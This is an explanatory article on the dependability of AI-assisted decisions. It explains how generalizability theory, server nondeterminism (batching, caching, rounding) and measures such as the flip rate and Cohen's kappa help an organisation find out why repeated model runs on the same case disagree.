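# Dependability of AI-assisted decisions: finding out why repeated runs disagree

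## What makes an AI-assisted decision dependable

An AI-assisted decision is one that an organisation reaches with the help of an AI model, such as whether to pay a benefit, shortlist an applicant or hold back an invoice. The decision is dependable to the degree that it would have been the same under other conditions the organisation considers equally acceptable, for example on another day, on another server or with another approved set of instructions. Psychologists and educational researchers developed this idea for tests and ratings, where two markers may give the same essay different marks. They built a branch of statistics, generalizability theory, to measure how much each source contributes to the disagreement. A large language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) can likewise give two different answers to the same request, and researchers who test AI systems have since adopted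 these methods.

### One claim, two decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI workflow to process claims for hardship payments. The office, claims and numbers are all invented. The workflow reads the claim form and supporting documents, looks up the office's policy and gives the claim an urgency score from 0 to 100. It recommends "approve" for scores of 60 or above and "refer to an officer" for scores below 60, which means the claimant waits while a person reads the file.

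On Monday, a claim from a woman who has lost her job scores 63, and the workflow recommends approval. On Tuesday, a clerk who is unsure whether Monday's result was saved submits the same documents again. This time the claim scores 58, and the workflow recommends referral.

Nobody at the office has knowingly changed anything, but conditions may still have differed between the two runs. The supplier may have moved the model to other machines overnight, or a colleague may have uploaded a revised policy document. It is also possible that every recorded condition was the same both times, in which case the disagreement is called repeat noise. To find out which of these happened, the office first needs names for the things that could have changed.

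### Sorting the things that can change

A run is one complete execution of the workflow on one case, ending in a decision or a failure, so the Monday and Tuesday executions are two runs of one case. The decision that counts is the one recorded in the case file. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes an agent's final message from the outcome in its engineering guidance on testing agents, which are models that act in several steps using tools. An agent may end with a message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

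Two runs can differ because of the model, the workflow or the run configuration. The model is the trained AI model, identified by its exact version. The workflow is everything built around the model: prompts, document retrieval, tools, order of steps, rules and human review. The run configuration covers the settings and conditions of execution, including time limits and caching (the reuse of stored results).

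| Item | Source |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the language model | Model |
| A copy that the supplier has trained further on old claims | Model (a different one) |
| The prompt, meaning the written instructions to the model | Workflow |
| The policy documents that the workflow searches | Workflow |
| The tool that looks up a claimant's income | Workflow |
| The order of the steps | Workflow |
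| The rule that 60 or above means "approve" | Workflow |
| The officer's review of referred claims | Workflow |
| Temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each word | Run configuration |
| Reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers | Run configuration |
| The seed, a number that starts the random-number generator | Run configuration |
| The serving software and the hardware | Run configuration |

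None of these rows includes the claim itself. If the claimant had sent in a corrected payslip on Tuesday, the office would have had a new case, and a different score would not have counted as a disagreement.

Some items, such as reasoning effort, are harder to place than the table suggests. Effort is a setting that a clerk with the right permissions can change in a minute. Yet *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) defines a "model" as a language model together with its reasoning effort, so GPT-5 on high effort and GPT-5 on minimal effort count as two models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 (medium) separately. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, which compares the options a buyer could switch on, but it suits the claims office badly. If someone turned the effort down on Monday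 night, an analysis that counts effort as part of the model would attribute any resulting change to the model, and the office might look for a new supplier when it only needed to restore a setting. A published "difference between models" may also be partly a difference in effort.

A prompt belongs to the workflow because it contains the office's own rules about what makes a claim urgent. It can look like a setting, but changing it changes the policy, or at least how staff have expressed the policy.

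The scaffold is the part of a workflow that lets a model act in several steps. Hardy and colleagues note that current papers also call it a "harness" or even an "agent". Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the scaffold, from the evaluation harness, which is the software that runs tests, records the steps and grades the results. A program that submitted one claim twenty times overnight to see how often the answer changed would be an evaluation harness, not part of the claims workflow.

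### Dependable is not the same as right

Suppose three senior officers study the woman's claim at length and agree that it deserves a score of 70 and should be approved. The office then runs four versions of its workflow on the claim, five times each. The scores are again invented.

| Version | Five scores | Average | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 70, 71, 69, 70, 70 | 70 | 5 approve |
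| Consistent and wrong | 45, 46, 44, 45, 45 | 45 | 5 refer |
| Inconsistent but right on average | 50, 90, 55, 85, 70 | 70 | 3 approve, 2 refer |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 30, 65, 25, 62, 43 | 45 | 2 approve, 3 refer |

Rerunning the version that is consistent and wrong would not reveal its error, because its five scores agree almost perfectly. The error shows only when the scores are compared with the officers' judgement. The version that is right on average can still fail the claimant, because she receives the result of a single run, and two of the five runs make her wait. The office could average five runs for every claim, but that would be a different workflow and would cost more. The version that is inconsistent and wrong approves the claim in two of its runs, and a spot check of either one would pass it.

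Rabanser and colleagues build this separation into their measures. Their score for outcome consistency is highest when an agent either succeeds at a task on every attempt or fails on every attempt. They also point out that an agent that always fails at the same tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. The difference matters to the claims office. If the workflow always goes wrong on claims from self-employed people, the office can send all such claims straight to an officer, but if the errors could fall on any claim, it can't tell which ones to send.

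### When variation does harm

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. If both runs approve a claim but word their letters to the claimant differently, the difference harms no one as long as the letters give the same reasons. Wording matters when it changes the reasons, because a refused claimant may have to answer them on appeal.

Differences in the path to a decision matter more in some uses than in others. One run might check income before policy, while another checks policy first. Rabanser and colleagues count such differences against an agent because they change how it can fail and make it harder to audit. But they accept that varied paths may be welcome in open-ended creative work, and they let users leave the measure out. A benefits office will probably want to include it.

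Inconsistent approvals and denials, by contrast, erode users' trust, they write. In the claims office, such inconsistency also raises a question of fairness, because two people in the same position may be treated differently for no reason that anyone could give them. The size of a change in score is a poor guide to whether the decision changes. A claim that scores 82 on Monday and 90 on Tuesday is approved both times, whereas the woman's score moved by only five points and crossed the approval threshold.

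### Shifts, interactions and what the score is for

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the scores from their average. The office wants some of the spread among claims, because some claims are more urgent than others. The rest comes from the conditions under which the workflow scored them. In generalizability theory, a facet is a kind of condition that may vary, and the total variance is the sum of one component for the cases, one for each facet, and one for each interaction.

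An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. Brennan's 1992 teaching module *Generalizability Theory* illustrates this with a hypothetical writing test in which each person writes on several topics and several raters mark each essay. For a single essay with a single rater, real differences between writers account for a variance of 0.25. Differences in topic difficulty add 0.06, and differences in rater strictness add 0.02. The interaction between persons and topics adds 0.15, far more than either, because different people do well on different topics.

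The same distinction applies when the claims office changes its prompt. Three hypothetical claims score 72, 58 and 40. If a new prompt adds five points to every claim, the scores become 77, 63 and 45, and the order stays the same. If the new prompt instead affects only claims from self-employed people, and the second claim is from a self-employed person, the scores might become 72, 75 and 40. This is an interaction between prompt and case, and here it also changes the order.

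*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) contains a small real example of both patterns, with three models in four scaffolds. The react scaffold gave the worst result for all three models, which is close to a general shift. The few-shot scaffold was among the two best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but second-worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which illustrates an interaction. Sonnet was ahead of Haiku by a single task under each of the other three scaffolds, so the numbers are too small to show how large such interactions usually are.

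Whether a general shift matters depends on how the office uses the score. Officers take the referred claims in order of urgency, and only the ranking matters for that queue, so adding five points to every claim changes nothing. The recommendation, however, compares each score with a fixed threshold of 60, so the same five points change the claim at 58 from "refer" to "approve". Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call the first kind of decision relative and the second absolute. The difficulty of the particular test a person took adds error to their result in an absolute decision, but it doesn't affect a relative decision if everyone took the same test.

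The theory therefore has two summary figures. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance due to real differences between cases when only their ranking matters. The index of dependability is the same share when the score itself matters, so shifts that affect every case also count as error. With three topics and two raters, Brennan's writing test has a coefficient of 0.74 and an index of 0.68. The index is never higher than the coefficient, so an office that cited the coefficient to support its approvals could overstate how dependable they are.

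The position of the threshold matters too. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, describes a version of the index that takes the cut score into account and rises as the average score moves away from the cut. A five-point variation between runs will change many decisions if most claims score between 55 and 65, but not if most score in the 20s or the 90s.

### Two meanings of one word

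"Dependability" has come into this subject from two directions, and the two meanings disagree about the table of four versions above.

In measurement theory, the term "dependability" goes back to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, which Brennan calls the defining treatment of generalizability theory. Older test theory had split a score into a true score and a single random error. Cronbach and his colleagues, quoted by Shavelson and Webb, describe the score a decision maker has as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose", since a score from another examiner or another day would have done equally well. The ideal basis for the decision would be something like the person's average over all the acceptable observations, which they call the universe score. A measurement is dependable if the score in hand estimates that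 average closely. The average need not be correct, so the workflow that scores the woman's claim at 45 every time is highly dependable in this sense.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It adds a second definition that can serve as a test, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A failure is any departure from correct service, so dependability includes correctness. It also includes availability, safety, integrity and ease of maintenance. The specification itself can be at fault, as it would be if 60 were the wrong cutoff for the office to use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this engineering sense of dependability to AI.

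If the office's rules allow only one right answer for the woman's claim, the disagreement between Monday's and Tuesday's runs shows that one of them failed by the engineers' definition, but not which one. If the rules give the office discretion to choose either answer, neither run failed, but the office still has two outcomes for the same facts.

The word "reliability" similarly has two senses, which can confuse anyone comparing the recent papers. Hardy and colleagues use it in the measurement sense, meaning whether a score or ranking would hold up under other conditions. Rabanser and colleagues take it from safety engineering and give it four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The measurement sense is more useful for finding out why two runs disagree, because it comes with a method for dividing the disagreement into parts. An office that wants to defend its decisions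 to claimants must also check separately that they are correct.

### Dependable across which changes?

In the measurement sense, a decision can be dependable only across a stated set of changes, and somebody has to choose that set. In Brennan's writing test, the investigator decides which topics and raters would be acceptable, and another investigator may decide differently.

The choice changes the result considerably. With topics and raters both free to vary, the writing test had a coefficient of 0.74. When Brennan treats the three topics as fixed, the coefficient for the same essays and marks rises to 0.88, because the investigator no longer claims anything about how people would write on other topics.

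Hardy and colleagues found the same thing in the records of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. The ranking of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, stayed largely stable when the tasks changed. The ranking of the underlying models was much less stable when the scaffold could change too. They note that a system can be repeatable within one scaffold even though its rank depends heavily on that scaffold.

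When a claims office says that its workflow is dependable, we need to know which changes would leave its recommendations the same. The office might mean only that a claim submitted twice in one afternoon gets the same recommendation. It might also mean that the recommendation would stay the same if the supplier changed its hardware, if the prompt were reworded without changing its meaning, or if a newer model replaced the current one. Each of these is a stronger assertion than the one before, and getting the same recommendation twice in one afternoon doesn't show that a newer model would give it too.

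## Why the same request can give different answers

The workflow processed the woman's hardship claim on Monday and again on Tuesday, with the same form and documents. Each time, it searched the office's policies, looked up her income, sent everything to a model on a supplier's machines and waited a limited time for an answer. Any of these steps can alter the result, even if nobody at the office changes a setting.

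### Changed documents and data

Suppose the search tool passes the model the five policy passages that best match a claim. On Monday evening a colleague uploads a new leaflet. When the clerk submits the same claim again on Tuesday, a passage from the leaflet takes fifth place and a passage about recent redundancy drops out, so the model receives different text.

The income lookup can also change the answer if the woman's former employer files a final payslip overnight, although new facts like these make it a new case. The claim form looks the same either way, so the office can tell what happened only if each run saves the passages and figures the model received.

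### A changed model under an unchanged name

An office that rents a model usually requests it by name over the internet, and the supplier decides which model runs under that name. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on removing identifying details from the notes of children with cancer. They used all eight through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, which can update a model without changing its identifier. They had no evidence that any model changed, but the identifiers could not have revealed a change. Because their software had not logged the time of each call, they could say only that the results describe the models as Bedrock served them between 30 May and 28 June 2026.

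An office can look for silent changes by sending the same control cases at intervals and comparing the results with stored ones. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran a strict check of this kind before moving an experiment to another rented computer. The new machine repeated two earlier passes through 80 test tasks. Every token (a word or piece of a word) and the probability the model gave it matched the stored results.

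Exact matching won't work on a hosted model whose answers already vary, so the office has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose a borderline control claim was approved in 2 of 20 runs when the office signed off the workflow, and in 9 of 20 runs this week. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives about a 3% chance of a split at least that uneven if nothing had changed. An office with thirty control claims could easily see one such split by chance, so it should rerun the suspect claim before complaining to the supplier. Even a clear result would not show whether the supplier had changed the model, the serving software or the hardware.

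### Caching and batching

The supplier's server commonly saves work in two ways, prefix caching and batching. With prefix caching, the server keeps the intermediate numbers it computed for the opening of a request and reuses them when another request opens with the same text. This suits agents especially well because they resend their whole growing transcript at every step. Patodiya cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41 to 80%. With batching, the server processes requests from several users at the same time.

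Both techniques affect how the server groups the numbers it adds up. In exact arithmetic the grouping would make no difference, but computer arithmetic is not exact, so the grouping can change the answer. Neither technique mixes one user's text into another's answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Imagine a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, and use it to add 1230, 4 and 4.

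- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1230 again.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the small numbers make 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240.

Computers keep more digits in this "floating-point" format, but they round in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero. When the program shuffled the numbers 10,000 times and added them in each order, it produced 102 different totals.

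A language model computes each token from many long sums, which the server divides among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that how the sums are divided matters more than the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which engineers often blame for the varying answers. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. But the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy when a batch contains few requests, while each core can take whole sums when the batch contains many. This changes the partial totals and how they are rounded.

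On this account, a server that received the same set of requests would return identical answers. But the claims office controls only its own request and cannot see how busy the server is. LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang serving software, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changing the number or version of the GPUs could also noticeably change a model's responses.

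### From a rounding difference to a different word

Before it writes a token, a model gives every candidate a number, called a logit, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities. Suppose the model is about to write the first digit of the woman's urgency score. The digit "6" has a logit of 14.21 and the digit "5" has 14.19. If rounding on a busier server shifts the gap by 0.03 in favor of "5", then "5" has the higher logit. A claim that would have scored in the sixties now scores in the fifties, and the workflow refers it to an officer.

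Such flips need a near tie between the top two candidate tokens. Patodiya compared the tokens one compressed model chose with and without caching. When the top two candidates were between 0.1 and 0.3 apart, 22 of 90 tokens changed. When they were between 1 and 3 apart, 4 of 629 changed, and none of the 8,038 tokens with a wider gap did.

Random sampling can change a token without any rounding difference. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token according to its probability, so the woman's two digits would come up almost equally often. Even if "6" led by 3, the software would still pick "5" in about one draw in 21. A fixed seed makes the software repeat its random draws, but if the probabilities shift slightly, a draw close to the boundary between two tokens can still select the other token.

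At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the candidate with the highest logit. This makes answers much more consistent by removing the random draw, but rounding can still make them differ.

### What temperature zero leaves behind

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

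The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of how many other requests share the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code, so a finished version would probably be faster. SGLang now offers a deterministic mode based on this work, but an operator has to switch it on.

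Users of a hosted model may not be able to set the temperature. Palacios and colleagues requested a temperature of zero throughout, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting with a message that it was "deprecated for this model". Bedrock's interface also had no option to set a seed.

In a two-step pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed identifying details from each note, and Opus then restored anything Sonnet had removed unnecessarily. The results were scored with F1, which combines the share of identifying details removed with the share of removals that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Over five trials on the same ten notes, the pipeline's F1 ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, and its unnecessary removals from 116 to 327. When Sonnet worked alone at temperature zero, its F1 stayed between 0.905 and 0.910.

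Users cannot set the temperature for Opus, so they cannot rule out random sampling, and Palacios and colleagues go too far in attributing its variation entirely to the supplier's infrastructure. The pipeline also had an extra step, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to Opus. In another of their tests, Sonnet processed 100 notes and then reviewed its own output, with the temperature at zero both times. It made between 500 and 700 unnecessary removals in two of the three trials and 1,524 in the third. Evidently, a second step can add a lot of variation even without a second model.

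### What a cache can hide

Patodiya tested caching separately from the other causes. The computer handled one request at a time, which ruled out batching effects, and used temperature zero and a fixed seed. Small open models worked through 80 tasks with simulated software tools, with about ten requests per task. With caching off, repeated passes produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. Turning caching on changed the token sequence in 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination.

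The effect was larger in quantized models, which store their numbers with fewer bits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Patodiya tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in four formats and repeated the tasks in ten random orders.

| Format | Tasks changed by caching | Typical shift in the gap between the top two tokens | Tokens with a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
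| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

The numerical disturbance caused by caching grew, while near ties were about equally common in every format and so can't explain the increase. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit model's numbers back to a 16-bit file and ran it through the 16-bit arithmetic, the share of changed tasks fell from 82% to 33%. The problem therefore came mainly from the routines that the serving software, llama.cpp, uses for compressed models. Other software may behave differently.

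llama.cpp also keeps whole past conversations in memory unless an operator disables the feature. With it enabled, two passes in a row disagreed on 31 of the 80 tasks, and with it disabled they disagreed on one. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each repeat, every repeat matched. The server was deterministic after all, but its answer depended on what it had processed earlier, which no record of the claim alone would contain.

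Most of these differences did not change the final answer. On 500 school maths problems, caching changed the 4-bit model's text in 45% of cases, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong. The model solved 453 problems without caching and 459 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent tasks can't show whether longer work is more vulnerable, because the small models failed most of them anyway.

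### How one early difference grows

In a workflow with several steps, a changed word can alter what the model looks up next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus studied this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 reported software faults with automated tests that check each repair. They put three models in two scaffolds each, at temperature zero and at the temperature that each model's developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

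For each combination of model and scaffold, the best pass solved between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. Results varied even at temperature zero, where the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 19.8% of the tasks in one pass and 25.2% in another.

These totals understate the disagreement on individual tasks, because a success gained on one task cancels out a success lost on another. In R2E-Gym, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and another 37.4% only some of the time, for a total of 52.9% solved at least once.

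The runs diverged early: for DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues follow one pair of runs in detail, in which Qwen3-32B worked on a bug in the web framework Django at temperature zero. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

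They expect longer tasks to magnify such differences further, which is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones or separate the effects of batching, caching and the tools. In the claims workflow, the equivalent of the Django case would be a slightly different search query that returns a different policy passage, so that the model assesses the claim on different evidence from then on.

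Their results also suggest that setting the temperature to zero can make a model perform worse. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both. An office that lowers the temperature to get steadier decisions should check that the decisions have not become worse.

### Time limits, memory and retries

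A run that takes a longer path may reach the time limit before reaching a decision, especially on a slow or overloaded machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that differences between machines alone can shift agents' scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between leading models. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources.

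ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes the experiments, which covered six levels of resources. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Larger allowances also let agents solve problems they previously couldn't, so extra resources can change what a workflow can do as well as how often it fails. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

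Retries can also change the result, because each one is a fresh attempt that may end differently. The software that Palacios and colleagues used retried a failed call up to three times, which is ordinary practice. If the claims office keeps only the attempt that succeeded, it cannot see how often the workflow timed out or on whose claims. Claimants with long files would probably be affected most, because their runs take longest.

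### A record of each run

The office can fix some of these conditions in advance, which engineers call pinning. Where it can't, it should log what happened.

| Condition | How to pin it | What to log otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or the office's own copy | Name sent and returned, time of each call, latest control results |
| Prompts, rules and threshold | Approved version | Full text in force |
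| Policy documents | Frozen copy of the search index | Passages returned, in order, with document versions |
| Income and other live data | Saved copy, for tests only | Query, answer and time |
| Temperature, seed and reasoning effort | Fixed values | Values sent, and any that the supplier refused |
| Batching | Batch-invariant software | Whether the supplier offers it and had it on |
| Caching | Off, or reset before each run | Number of reused tokens, if the server reports it |
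| Serving software and hardware | Fixed version and machine type | Whatever the supplier discloses |
| Time, memory and retries | Fixed limits | Every attempt, with its duration and reason for failure |

The log should record both what the office requested and what took effect. When Patodiya told llama.cpp to erase its cache, the software reported success but left the cache intact. Another serving program, vLLM, returned no count of reused tokens even though its log showed that the cache was in use. Anyone who relied on either response would have misread the experiment.

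*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) states that when a model's output decides what a workflow does next, the record must identify at least the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch taken. For the woman's first run, that means the named model, her documents and the retrieved passages, the rule that 60 or above means "approve", and the approval. The office should also record the score of 63, because another run may not reproduce it.

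With such a record, the office can re-execute a run or replay it. Re-executing a run means sending the claim through the workflow again. Using today's versions shows what the office would decide now. If the supplier still offers the same model, the office can also re-execute the run several times with Monday's recorded versions and settings to see how often conditions like Monday's lead to approval.

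Replay feeds the recorded intermediate outputs back into the workflow. It can show whether the workflow applied the rule correctly to a score of 63, or whether a threshold of 65 would have changed the outcome of the claim. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds replay into a rule engine that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The engine stores the evidence, the time and a code that identifies the policy version, so an auditor can test an old request against the old policy after the policy has changed. Replay gives the same decision every time because no language model takes part in that step.

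A replay of Monday's run on the woman's claim will end in approval every time, because the score of 63 is one of its inputs. The office can find out whether the model would produce that score again only by re-executing the run.

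## Measuring how often repeated runs disagree

If the office reran the woman's claim twenty times, it would learn how often the workflow approves that claim, but very little about its other claims. To learn about those, it has to run a sample of claims several times each, keep conditions as constant as it can, and count the disagreements. It is harder to decide which claims to include, what counts as a disagreement and which measure to report than to do the counting, because the published measures can give very different impressions of the same runs.

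### Setting up the test

The cases should be a random sample of the claims the office actually receives. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) illustrates how much the selection matters. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide from titles and abstracts which research papers deserved a full reading. Two runs a day apart, with the same prompt and files, disagreed on 94 of 1,131 papers, or 8.3%. But one of the researchers had already removed 4,160 papers whose titles showed they were irrelevant. If those papers had been included and both runs had rejected them all, the disagreement rate would have been 1.8%. Both rates would be correct, the first for papers that need some judgement and the second for everything the search found. An office that adds extra borderline claims to its sample should report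 the results for those claims separately.

The office then holds constant every condition it can, logs the rest and runs each claim K times. Each repeat has to be a new run. If the workflow returns a stored result for a claim it has already processed, the office will measure perfect agreement even if new runs would disagree.

Measuring disagreement also requires a rule for what counts as the same decision. A sensible rule is to treat decisions as the same if they have the same consequences. For hardship claims, the obvious choice is to compare recommendations, so scores of 63 and 71 agree because they lead to the same recommendation, while 61 and 59 do not. Figalová and her colleagues gave the model four options, including "unclear", and then merged them into "keep" and "reject", because papers marked "include" and "unclear" both went forward for a full reading.

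Broad categories can still hide differences between runs. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, tested whether language models can write the input files for particle-physics software. They gave one small model the same request 100 times. Every output failed, so the runs agreed perfectly when scored as pass or fail. All 100 outputs broke the software's format rules, but 58 also had missing or wrong physics. Similarly, the claims office's workflow might refer the same claim every time but for different reasons. If claimants receive the reasons, the office should compare those too.

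Researchers treat failed runs differently. Singh and Vempati exclude timeouts and server errors and repeat the call, to test the model rather than the network. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, stopped each run after 120 seconds and counted a failure as a wrong answer, since a user would have received nothing. A failed run also leaves the claims office without an answer, but the office has no reason to record a timeout as "refer" and can treat failure as a third outcome. A claim with four approvals and one timeout then counts as a 4–1 split, whereas it would look unanimous if the office discarded the timeout. The office should also report the failure rate separately, because a claim that times out on all five runs shows no disagreement.

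### One hundred claims, five runs each

Suppose the office runs 100 claims five times each, and all 500 runs end in a decision. The numbers are invented.

| Split among the five runs | Claims | Disagreeing pairs of runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 80 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 12 | 4 |
| 3–2 | 8 | 6 |

This table, with a list of the 20 claims that split, is more useful than any single number the office could calculate from it, though people will ask for one.

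**Unanimity** is the share of claims on which all K runs agree, here 80%. It's easy to explain, but it falls as K rises, because every extra run is another chance to disagree. If the workflow approves a claim with probability p, all K runs agree with probability

p^K + (1 − p)^K

If each run has a 90% chance of approving a claim, all runs agree 82% of the time with two runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Had the office kept only two of its five runs, chosen at random, the expected unanimity rate for the same workflow would have been 90.4%. A unanimity rate therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs. It also doesn't distinguish a 4–1 split from a 3–2 split.

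**Pairwise agreement** is the chance that two runs of the same claim agree, and the **flip rate** is the chance that they don't. Five runs make ten pairs. If a of the K runs end in approval, the share of pairs that disagree is

a(K − a) ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

In a 4–1 split, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, and in a 3–2 split, 6 of the 10 do. The average over all the claims is (80 × 0 + 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.096, so the flip rate is 9.6% and pairwise agreement is 90.4%.

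The flip rate is probably the best headline figure for the office. It measures how likely a second run is to come out differently, which is what a claimant would want to know, and its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. Its scale is easy to misread, though. For a single claim it estimates 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Tossing a coin for every claim would give a flip rate of 50%, so 9.6% is about a fifth of the way to pure chance.

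The flip rate is an average, so it also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across claims. A rate of 9.6% could mean that every claim has about a 5% chance of getting the less common decision on any run, or that most claims are stable and a few are close to a coin toss. The second reading fits the office's table better, because the first would produce only about two 3–2 splits in 100 claims, and there are eight. Among the 20 claims that split, the flip rate is 48%, so the office should look for what they have in common.

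### A score from zero to one

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. When a claim has just two possible decisions, the office can use the share of approvals instead and get the same result. A 5–0 split scores 1, a 4–1 split 0.36 and a 3–2 split 0.04, so the 100 claims average about 0.85.

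With two possible decisions, this is the flip rate on another scale. A little algebra gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 2 × flip rate × (K − 1)/K

The effect of the number of runs is easy to overlook. For the same workflow, the expected score is 0.90 with two runs per claim, 0.85 with five and 0.81 with a very large number. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs throughout, so their comparisons between models are fair, but their scores aren't directly comparable with a score based on two runs. They also acknowledge in the published paper that an earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so figures taken from the preprint need checking.

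They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts can't score below 0.64, however its failures are distributed, while one that succeeds on half can score anything from 0 to 1. The measure also records only success or failure, so two different wrong answers count as consistent.

Their experiment covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at the 165 questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. It also made five attempts at each of 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but the experiment left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it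 and used one scaffold per benchmark.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. A weak model can also score well by failing the same tasks every time, which is the explanation they offer for models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Without accuracy figures, a high consistency score could reflect either fewer ways of solving a task or repeated failure.

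### Agreement beyond chance

Two runs can agree by luck. If a workflow approved 90% of claims at random, two runs would both approve 81% of them and both refer 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two screening runs by Figalová and colleagues can serve as a worked example.

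| | Second run kept | Second run rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First run kept | 454 | 39 |
| First run rejected | 55 | 583 |

The runs agreed on 1,037 of the 1,131 papers, or 91.7%. The first run kept 43.6% of the papers and the second 45.0%. Two unrelated runs with those rates would both keep 19.6% and both reject 31.0%, so they would agree on 50.6% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506), or 0.83.

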